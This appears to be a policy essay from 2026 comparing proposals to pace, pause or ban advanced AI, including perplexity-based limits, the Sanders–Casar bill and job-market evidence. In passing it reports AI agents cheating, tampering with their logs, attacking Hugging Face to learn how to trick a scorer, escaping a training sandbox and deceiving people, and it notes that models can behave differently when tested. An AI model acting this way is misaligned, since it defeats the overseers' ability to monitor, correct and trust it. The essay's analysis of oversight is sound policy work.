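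He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too large to give up, and that careful developers can build it safely. He also defends what he calls the "race to the top," in which a company that sets a good example pushes its rivals to copy it. He admits that the example works best when it comes from the leading company, but that a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

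### OpenAI's proposal

On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different version of the same idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

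Amodei mostly wants to control how quickly models improve, while Altman and Brockman want to control how far they get before safeguards catch up. Their approach makes more sense if danger appears at particular levels of ability, because a company that reaches a dangerous level slowly still has a dangerous model. It also places greater demands on the people who choose the levels. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that did not. Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but no company can break the rule until someone sets a numerical limit and specifies a safeguard.

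### Perplexity, the suggested yardstick

OpenAI does suggest a unit of measurement. A language model begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so a lower score is better.

Suppose a passage contains three tokens, and the model predicted them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64, the probability of the whole passage. The cube root of 1/64 is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. A perfect predictor would score 1, while a score of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

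Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they also call the *loss*. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In the example the loss is about 1.39.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the company's own loss scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The small differences compound with every token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about 10 billion times higher than a model with a loss of 0.99 does.

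Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to emerge when models reach a loss, a measure of prediction error, of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects today's main methods of auditing models to keep getting less reliable. He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits," based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to go further. One example he gives of a milestone for that progress is a successor to reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

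There may not be much time to agree on the first limit. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February, according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. The new rate is based on less than a year of models, though, and OpenAI tested them on a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) considers this possible but doubtful.

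Perplexity has an advantage over the most familiar alternative, measuring the computing power used in training. Companies keep finding ways to get more from the same number of chips. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity would catch those gains when they improve pretraining.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with basing a limit on it.

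One is that it leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good outputs, such as correct solutions to problems. Kaplan compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
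| o3 | about 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is 12 points behind it in capability. OpenAI's history also supports Kaplan. According to thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining, though they were released almost three years apart. If the industry had agreed in 2023 to stay just below GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could still have made most of the progress it made through late 2025.

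Kaplan's next objection is that a company can change its score without changing how capable its model is. Developers can adjust what goes into training or how they format the test, and the way a model divides up text also affects the result. Suppose two models give the same passage exactly the same probability, and the total loss is 91. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 0.91, the same as GPT-4's. If the other splits it into 130 tokens, its loss per token is 0.70, the level at which Pachocki expects transformative abilities. This matters in practice because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, as Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this problem. But each company also tests its models on its own private code, so Kaplan thinks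 outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the numbers.

He also warns that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. This worry is plausible because reinforcement learning rewards models for high scores, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick a scorer.

A cap could still slow progress somewhat. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that capability among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity has risen about 52% as fast as it has at the open-weight frontier. If frontier companies behaved the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, since a company that could no longer improve its pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving its models.

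The two chief scientists agree more than they appear to in this exchange. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements," and Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan's measures relate more directly to the dangers, but models that recognize a test can behave differently during it, and Pachocki expects them to get better at recognizing tests. A base model's loss is much harder for the model to distort.

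### Objections from both sides

Advocates of a pause object that under pacing, every company would still be training its next model and trying to reach each limit first. After OpenAI published its scores, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants an international halt, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki concedes that this is also true of the next level. A company that sets its limit at a loss of 0.70 because 0.76 turned out to be tolerable is guessing, and a dangerous ability could appear at 0.72.

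Amodei answers that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely. Pause advocates object that this leaves the judgment with Anthropic, but they partly agree with him on recursive self-improvement. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan it would be "insane" to hand over the controls to a system that isn't clearly aligned. Amodei's speed limit is also meant to prevent that, though he would let AI do far more of the work under supervision than most pause advocates would accept.

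People who favor acceleration say slowing down is unnecessary. Trump thinks the worst dangers won't happen, and Sacks thinks companies can handle the rest themselves. OpenAI has since given Sacks another example of voluntary restraint. Altman and Brockman say the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Accelerationists can also quote Amodei's June essay, in which he warned that regulators often lack the information they need and that rules written too early can miss the real risks.

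Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost." A company will find it harder to accept losing ground to competitors before anything has gone wrong, when a precaution is most useful. The accelerationists have a stronger point about premature rules. Kaplan's figures show that the first numerical pacing limit anyone proposed would have missed much of the progress it was supposed to govern, and a law that set that limit would be hard to correct.

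### Breaking a pacing rule

To prove that a company had broken the 60-to-90-day wait, an inspector would have to show that the new model was much stronger than the last one and that it had helped build its successor, both of which are matters of degree. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code in June, so a rule that counted every use by an engineer would catch ordinary office work, while a rule that counted only full automation would miss almost everything. The easiest version to enforce would list particular jobs, such as writing training code or running training experiments, and bar the new model from them until the wait was over. An inspector could then check the company's logs to see whether it had complied.

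A company can break the rule without releasing anything, so hardly anyone outside it could see a violation. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic sells, but customers could not have learned that from its products.

Embedded evaluators could, because they could read the logs, rerun the tests and talk to the staff. Amodei compares them with bank supervisors, but bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers. Until a law changes this, AI evaluators need a company's permission to work inside it, and the company decides what they may publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR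 had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence.

An arrangement like that might satisfy a regulator, who mostly needs to know whether a company crossed the line. It would be less reassuring to a rival that is holding back its own models and wants proof that everyone else is too. The evaluators would therefore need a reputation for independence, but the field is small. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, wrote *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Such collaboration is normal in science and may be the only way to get access, but Sacks could cite it to support his complaint about entangled evaluators.

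Even honest insiders can miss things. OpenAI took days to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and an evaluator who relied on the same monitoring would probably have missed the connection too.

### What the companies have done so far

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. It plans to bring in several organizations and give them access similar to what its internal risk assessment teams have. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports three figures that outsiders could follow over time: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. With these disclosures and Kaplan's loss curve, the public knows much more about the company than it did in the summer.

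Anthropic has not slowed to the pace Amodei recommends for everyone. METR found the company moving about twice as fast as a year before, and its November model came after his September essay. Anthropic writes that it expects its figures would shift if companies coordinated on pacing. Its pace is consistent with his view that a company gains little by slowing alone, but it means Anthropic's commitments so far mostly concern what others can see.

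OpenAI, by contrast, did stop work for a time in September. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards that month while insisting that pacing did not mean stopping. In November OpenAI published the scores of 13 models, even though this helps competitors judge its progress, and Apollo Research has announced a pilot with the company toward embedded evaluations. By late November OpenAI had trained a model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, but it had not said at what loss it would stop.

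## The case for a pause or a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders thinks that slowing down is too weak a response. In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause AI and jail violators. Introducing it, Sanders said that a driver racing towards a cliff doesn't ease off the gas: "You hit the brakes" (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). People who want to stop disagree about what should stop, for how long, and what would have to happen before work resumed.

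### Why stop instead of slowing down

The argument begins with failures in how companies control their models. Developers train a model to behave well, test it before release and monitor it in use, and in 2026 each of these methods failed at one or more leading companies. OpenAI's agents cheated and tampered with their logs, Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal how recklessly its models would act, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach by its own agents.

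None of those failures did lasting damage, but supporters of a pause worry that a future one could. Engineers made flying safe partly by studying crashes, and they could apply the lessons because plenty of engineers and airplanes remained after each crash. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, or helped someone release a new virus, people might never get to apply what they learned. Sanders told reporters he feared a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Humanity survived both, so a person can share his fear without expecting extinction, but some of the bill's supporters do expect something worse. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take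 a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports.

Congress usually writes rules after a disaster, but safeguards written after such a failure would come too late. Drafting a law, setting up an agency and hiring people who understand the technology takes years, while companies now release stronger models every few months. A pause would give the government time to put rules in place before companies release more powerful models.

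Sanders and Casar also argue that the companies have already agreed in principle to stop if their systems become too dangerous. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, quotes earlier promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" in that case. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The office says none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. That was too harsh even on September 3, when the office published it, because OpenAI had delayed its frontier training runs after the July attack. But each company decides when its promise applies, and none of their halts has lasted.

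The case for stopping therefore depends on which mistake is easier to undo. A country that pauses unnecessarily loses some years of progress but can start again, while one that goes ahead when it should have paused may not get another chance. This is a good argument, but its supporters sometimes overstate it, because a pause can also do irreversible harm if patients die waiting for a cure it delays. A pause also reduces the danger only if people use the time to develop better methods of control, which nobody can guarantee. Amodei accepts most of the same premises and still opposes a pause, largely because he thinks authoritarian governments would keep building.

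### What would stop, and what would restart it

A pause can be set to end on a fixed date. The 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months, so the minimum would have run out that autumn whether or not anyone had learned to control a stronger model. A pause can also last until specific conditions are met, however long that takes, while a ban stays in force unless lawmakers repeal it.

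The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, with signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office from earlier in 2026, quotes the statement in its findings.

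Both conditions have to hold, so the prohibition would stay if nearly every researcher agreed that superintelligence was safe but most of the public still didn't want it, or if the public was enthusiastic but researchers were split. The public condition is unusual, because regulators don't normally ask voters whether they want a new drug or airplane once experts have found it safe. Supporters of this condition can reply that superintelligence would affect everyone, including people who never chose to use it.

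The statement is hard to apply as it stands. It doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, and AI researchers disagree about far more basic risks. Public buy-in could mean a poll, a referendum or an act of Congress. A law would have to settle these questions, which a short public statement can leave open.

The data center bill, which Sanders introduced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026, deals with the problem by giving the decision to Congress: construction of new AI data centers would stop until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the legislation would also have to expressly end the moratorium, so a weak AI law passed for another purpose would not lift it by accident.

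| Proposal | What stops | What continues | Who could end the halt | Test for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Use of existing models, and work on weaker ones | The companies, after at least six months | None beyond the date |
| 2025 Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | All other AI | Nobody named | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
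| Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez data center bill | New AI data centers and upgrades | Training and use of models in existing centers | Congress | A comprehensive AI law that expressly ends the halt |
| Sanders–Casar bill: pause | Development of advanced AI | Less powerful AI | A new federal department | The department has its staff and clear rules |
| Sanders–Casar bill: ban | Superintelligence | AI that the new department approves | Congress, by repealing the law | None |

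### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the most advanced AI below that level.

Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their official summary, give two definitions of superintelligence, and a system that meets either one would be illegal to develop or deploy:

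- *Performance.* The system shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks."
- *Danger.* The system is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The second definition comes closer to what most supporters of the ban fear, but it is harder to test. An agency can't let a model try to overthrow the government, so it would have to test smaller abilities, such as hacking and deceiving testers, and judge whether together they give the model the forbidden ability.

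The pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations, a threshold Stan takes from the bill's section-by-section summary. About 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are several years old, could do that much work in a month if each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around twice the threshold. The pause would therefore apply well beyond the most advanced models, since a company trying to build a model as large as the best one of 2023 would also have to wait. According to Congress Docket, a 2025 Senate bill set its threshold for advanced AI ten times higher.

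A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, would end the pause once it was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it. The department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage, which matters because a company can use a dangerous model internally without releasing it.

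This permanent system resembles the law Amodei outlined in November, which would also let the government block risky training. The main differences are that Sanders and Casar would stop development first, and that no company could ever get approval for superintelligence.

The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics," including the abilities to deceive people, to modify a system's own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Accounts differ on how the bill treats systems with these abilities. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on them, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because OpenAI's agents have already deceived people, so a ban could cover existing systems. The official summary suggests a middle course for some dangerous abilities, in which the department supervises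 their removal, but the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

A company that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty," meaning the government would dissolve it. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a developer could break the law by accident, as nobody could by building a nuclear weapon, since developers often can't predict what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. The penalties in the summary apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the law, so a prosecutor would probably have to show intent, and a company that broke the law unintentionally might have to stop and report it rather than face these penalties.

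Several AI company employees have endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that takes the same risks seriously, did not endorse it and called for something more measured. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress. Trump has taken the opposite position, telling the United Nations the day before the bill's introduction that "whoever wins superintelligence wins."

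### Would the ban cover models already on sale?

On a plain reading, the wording in the September 3 summary probably covers models already on sale. "Match or exceed" requires only equaling human performance, and "a broad range" need not mean all tasks, or even most. Current models can write and correct software, translate between languages, summarize legal documents and solve advanced mathematics problems. They would outperform an ordinary adult at most of these tasks.

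The answer changes if models are compared with experts. A leading model might match a good programmer but do worse than an experienced trial lawyer at deciding which witness to call. If the law required a system to equal the best specialist in every field, no model now on sale would qualify. The summary doesn't specify which humans set the standard, even though this matters more than anything else in the definition.

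The phrase "can easily be modified" makes the definition even broader. A developer can turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to a web browser and other programs, without retraining it. A model that didn't meet the definition as a chatbot could then meet it because of what it can do with those tools.

Sanders and Casar evidently don't want to destroy the products people use now. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs. The definition also seems to have narrowed before they introduced the bill. Stan writes that the bill text covers a system that *beats* human performance in *most* domains or tasks, and Fortune also uses the word "exceeds."

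The later wording is an improvement because the summary's wording would cover a model that equals people at writing and programming but is worse at most other mental work, and the later wording would exempt it. The result would still depend on how the department counted tasks and whom it compared the model with. If it divided office work into 1,000 tasks and used average workers for comparison, today's best models might already beat them at more than 500. They might not if it used specialists or counted fewer routine tasks. Specifying the tests and the human standard would solve much of this problem, but the department would have to keep updating the tests as companies learned to train models for them.

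### Slotkin's three-part pause

On December 7, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, called for a different kind of pause. She wants companies to immediately stop work on the most advanced models, stop building data centers, and stop selling powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Existing models and data centers could presumably keep running. She presented the plan as a matter of national security, which is also the main argument for developing AI faster.

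Slotkin wants a joint House and Senate committee to take charge of AI, modeled on the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946. Slotkin (2026) says it would have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry." A committee can't pass a law without votes in both chambers, so in practice it would write bills and press the full Congress to adopt them. It would also be the natural place to decide when a pause should end. McNamara (2026) reports in *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects* that her plan also includes an oversight agency and an AI Bill of Rights.

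Her proposal extends support for a pause beyond the party's progressive wing, where Sanders and Casar are leading figures. Stopping chips as well as models also answers some objections to their bill. But it would have greater drawbacks, because hospitals and businesses need computing power to run today's models, and a halt to new data centers would eventually limit that use too.

### The fear that a pause never ends

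Critics of a pause worry that temporary restrictions tend to become permanent. An agency that approves a dangerous model will be blamed, but few people will notice the benefits lost when it doesn't approve a model. Officials therefore have a reason to keep delaying approval by asking for more studies.

The wording of a pause can make this better or worse. Under the data center bill, Congress would have to act to end the moratorium, so anyone able to block legislation could keep it in place. The end of the Sanders–Casar pause depends on a department being "fully staffed," so a president could prolong it by leaving jobs empty, and the Senate could do the same by refusing to confirm the department's leaders. A president who wanted the pause over could quickly fill those jobs with people who would write lenient rules. In neither case would the end of the pause depend on whether anyone had learned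 to control advanced AI.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, collected examples of technological restraint in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) to answer people who thought slowing AI was impossible. Some of these restraints lasted much longer than others. Scientists lifted most of their 1970s moratorium on certain genetic experiments within a year, after agreeing on safety rules, but human cloning remains off limits decades later. The genetics moratorium had a clear task to complete, and researchers were eager to resume. A pause on AI would also face pressure from eager researchers, along with investors and a president who wants to beat China, so it may be more likely to end too soon than to last forever.

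A law could also expire after two years unless Congress voted to renew it. Supporters would then have to show that the pause was producing results, and the danger of an endless pause would mostly disappear. But a deadlocked Congress could end the pause by doing nothing, even if the models were no safer.

This reply doesn't support the permanent ban on superintelligence. Defenders of that ban have to argue either that superintelligence will never be safe enough or that a future Congress will repeal the ban if superintelligence becomes safe. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids this problem by stating what would have to change before its proposed ban could be lifted.

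### Computing power that piles up

A pause on training would not stop factories from making chips. If companies kept buying them, they could train a far larger model when the pause ended than when it began. AI researchers call this stored-up capacity a *computing overhang*.

A pause could end with the sudden and dangerous advance it is meant to prevent if companies keep adding chips while it lasts. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips to train its best model, and its supply then doubles every year. Without a pause, it might train its next models on 200,000, then 400,000, then 800,000 chips, and testers could learn from each one. After a three-year pause, it could go straight to 800,000. Researchers would probably also have found more efficient training methods by experimenting on small models during the pause, which would make the jump even larger.

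One answer is to stop the supply of AI chips from growing. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that AI can be stopped, but only by targeting the chips. Slotkin's halt on data centers would partly do this, since chips are of little use without buildings and power. A pause would also reduce demand for new chips, though companies would still want some to run existing models.

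The other answer is to lift the pause in steps. Because the Sanders–Casar department would see a company's plans before training began, it could approve a run on 200,000 chips and refuse one on 800,000 until testers had examined the smaller model. The overhang would still exist, but the company couldn't use it all at once. This approach works only while the department can resist pressure from companies with billions of dollars in idle chips. The overhang is a serious objection to a pause that covers only models and ends on a fixed date, but a much weaker one to a pause that leads into licensing.

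More efficient methods would also weaken the 10²⁵ limit during the pause, because models just under it would keep getting more capable. The department would need to lower the limit over time or test models' abilities directly.

### Work in secret and abroad

A ban might drive the work underground, where nobody could inspect it. This is more likely with smaller projects. The month-long run on 10,000 chips described earlier would use about as much electricity as 10,000 American homes, but it could pass for ordinary data center work, so someone might well cross the bill's threshold in secret. Competing with the frontier would take many times more chips and power, as well as hundreds of specialists who would all have to keep quiet. Some of those specialists already support a ban, and a large company that broke it would risk being dissolved.

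Companies would find it easier to move abroad than to hide. An American company that moved would lose its largest market if the department refused to let it sell in the United States, but that threat might not deter a foreign company. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would make it US policy to seek such an agreement and would use export controls in the meantime.

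Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Amodei said the next month that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites both men in support of the moratorium, although neither endorsed stopping alone.

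### Safety research during a halt

Researchers learn about dangerous behavior by studying models that show it. If no one trains stronger models, researchers can't study any new problems those models would have, and methods that work on today's systems may fail on later ones. Amodei made this argument against the 2023 letter, and it was reasonable then.

By his own account, though, researchers already have plenty to study in today's models. Nobody has yet shown a reliable way to prevent the recklessness that Anthropic found in its own models, so a pause of a year or two probably wouldn't leave safety researchers idle. A ten-year pause might leave them idle if they solved the problems they could see and had no way to find the next ones.

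A more immediate problem is that safety research often involves training. To test a remedy for deception, researchers may have to retrain a large model several times and compare the results. A pause on all further training of systems above 10²⁵ operations would stop those experiments and could even prevent a company from repairing a dangerous model it was still selling. The Sanders–Casar bill would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which implies that some retraining would be legal once the department existed. But the pause would start before then, so researchers would need an exemption from the pause's first day. The exemption would have to be narrow, because training that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too.

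## The case for putting national values and institutions first

People who hold the institutions-first view think a country's strength lies in its laws, its work, its families and towns, and the trust its citizens place in one another. They believe a country that damages these to get a better model makes itself weaker, so they want companies to build and sell AI on terms that put these things first. Besides asking whether a model is safe, which is the main question for pause advocates, they ask who loses work because of it, who pays for its electricity, and whether anyone consulted the town next to the data center.

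The case for putting national values and institutions first does not depend on a forecast of extinction. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has made this case more fully than anyone else in Congress. In *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*, published in First Things, he writes that AI is a tool and "not inherently evil." His complaints concern jobs, power bills and children, and almost all of them would still apply if models never improved again. Some of his allies fear much worse. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a statement of principles from March 2026, repeats the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence's call for a prohibition on superintelligence. But that is one of its 33 principles, and someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still accept most of the others.

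### A coalition with different reasons

The declaration's signers include Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The president of the National Association of Evangelicals and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, also signed. The signers want similar rules but would justify them very differently.

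Hawley's argument starts with work, which he says the Puritans saw as a calling that gives a person independence and a place in the community as well as a wage. He therefore rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment that some technology executives favor as a remedy for automation. He thinks paying people to do nothing would make their problem worse. He also disputes his own party's account of American prosperity, arguing that Americans have repeatedly shaped the market to serve moral ends. He cites the Homestead Act of 1862, which offered citizens 160 acres if they would work the land, and the labor movement, which won the eight-hour day. In June 2026 he told the Teamsters union that "mega corporations" had "lost their moral compass," according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

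Bannon is blunter, calling AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind," according to AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns his agenda will 'crush the working*, which cites ABC News. Speaking at a Washington event in September, he and Bernie Sanders agreed that AI companies had too much power. But *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Sanders wants Congress to act, while Bannon thinks legislation would take too long and prefers executive action by Trump.

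The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that earlier trade deals and automation gave companies short-term gains but hurt working families, so the federation wants workers to have a say before AI arrives. NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* (2026) covers Sanders's idea of giving the public a stake in the country's largest AI companies.

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026) reads it as shifting attention from who profits from AI to who controls the infrastructure that everyone else depends on. On October 30, Leo told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles are already known and that the world needs institutions to put them into practice, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers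 scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). This is close to the institutions-first view, but Leo especially had international institutions in mind, while Hawley, who cites the encyclical with approval, argues for a national covenant.

### Young people looking for work

The view's most testable claim is about jobs. Hawley cites a report in *The Economist* that nearly one in five American workers thinks AI or automation is likely to replace them, and an International Monetary Fund estimate that roughly 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI. Neither figure shows that anyone has lost work, because the first measures worry and the second includes jobs that AI might make easier.

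Better evidence comes from people at the start of their careers. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen rank occupations by their exposure to AI, then compare employment across them by age. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they used records from ADP, a large payroll company, and adjusted for conditions at each firm so that one company's bad year would not look like an effect of AI. They found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs. *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026) put employment in that group 19% below that of its peers. That figure is a gap between groups, not the share of young workers laid off, and the economists did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

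The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) similarly found that since late 2022, French employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada researchers, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, explains at least part of the drop.

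A November report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covering white-collar workers of all ages, found 1.5 million fewer American white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers name AI as a possible cause, but a comparison with an old trend can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of higher interest rates or the post-pandemic hiring boom.

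AI has probably closed off some entry-level work without yet reducing total employment by much. The report's finding that the gap comes from companies not hiring people, rather than from layoffs, matters more for policy. Advance notice and retraining help workers who have a job to lose, but do little for a graduate who never joins a company or a union. Hawley wants the government both to find out what is happening in the job market and to spend money helping workers adapt. The studies disagree so much that the money will be hard to target well without better information.

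### Why use might matter more than the frontier

Some strategists reach similar conclusions by asking what makes a country powerful. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026), published by the Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, argues that countries gain much more from using AI in factories, ports and hospitals than from having a slightly better model. It draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* argues that economic leadership goes to countries that spread a general-purpose technology widely. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but Ding thinks the United States pulled ahead because it had so many engineers who could put new machinery to use across its industries.

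They say China already uses AI widely. It runs 18 fully automated port terminals, is building 27 more, and installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes AI cameras that inspect the undersides of the Beijing–Shanghai bullet trains, work that mechanics used to do by crawling underneath.

Trust matters to this argument because people can refuse to use a technology. A nurse who doesn't believe a diagnostic system will ignore it, and workers who fear that AI will replace them will resist it. Klaassen and McDonald cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States and other Western democracies. They conclude that progress requires outside testing, public input and funded plans for displaced workers. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global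 AI Race* recommends public demonstrations in libraries, like those the Rural Electrification Administration held in the 1930s to show farm families that refrigerators were safe and useful.

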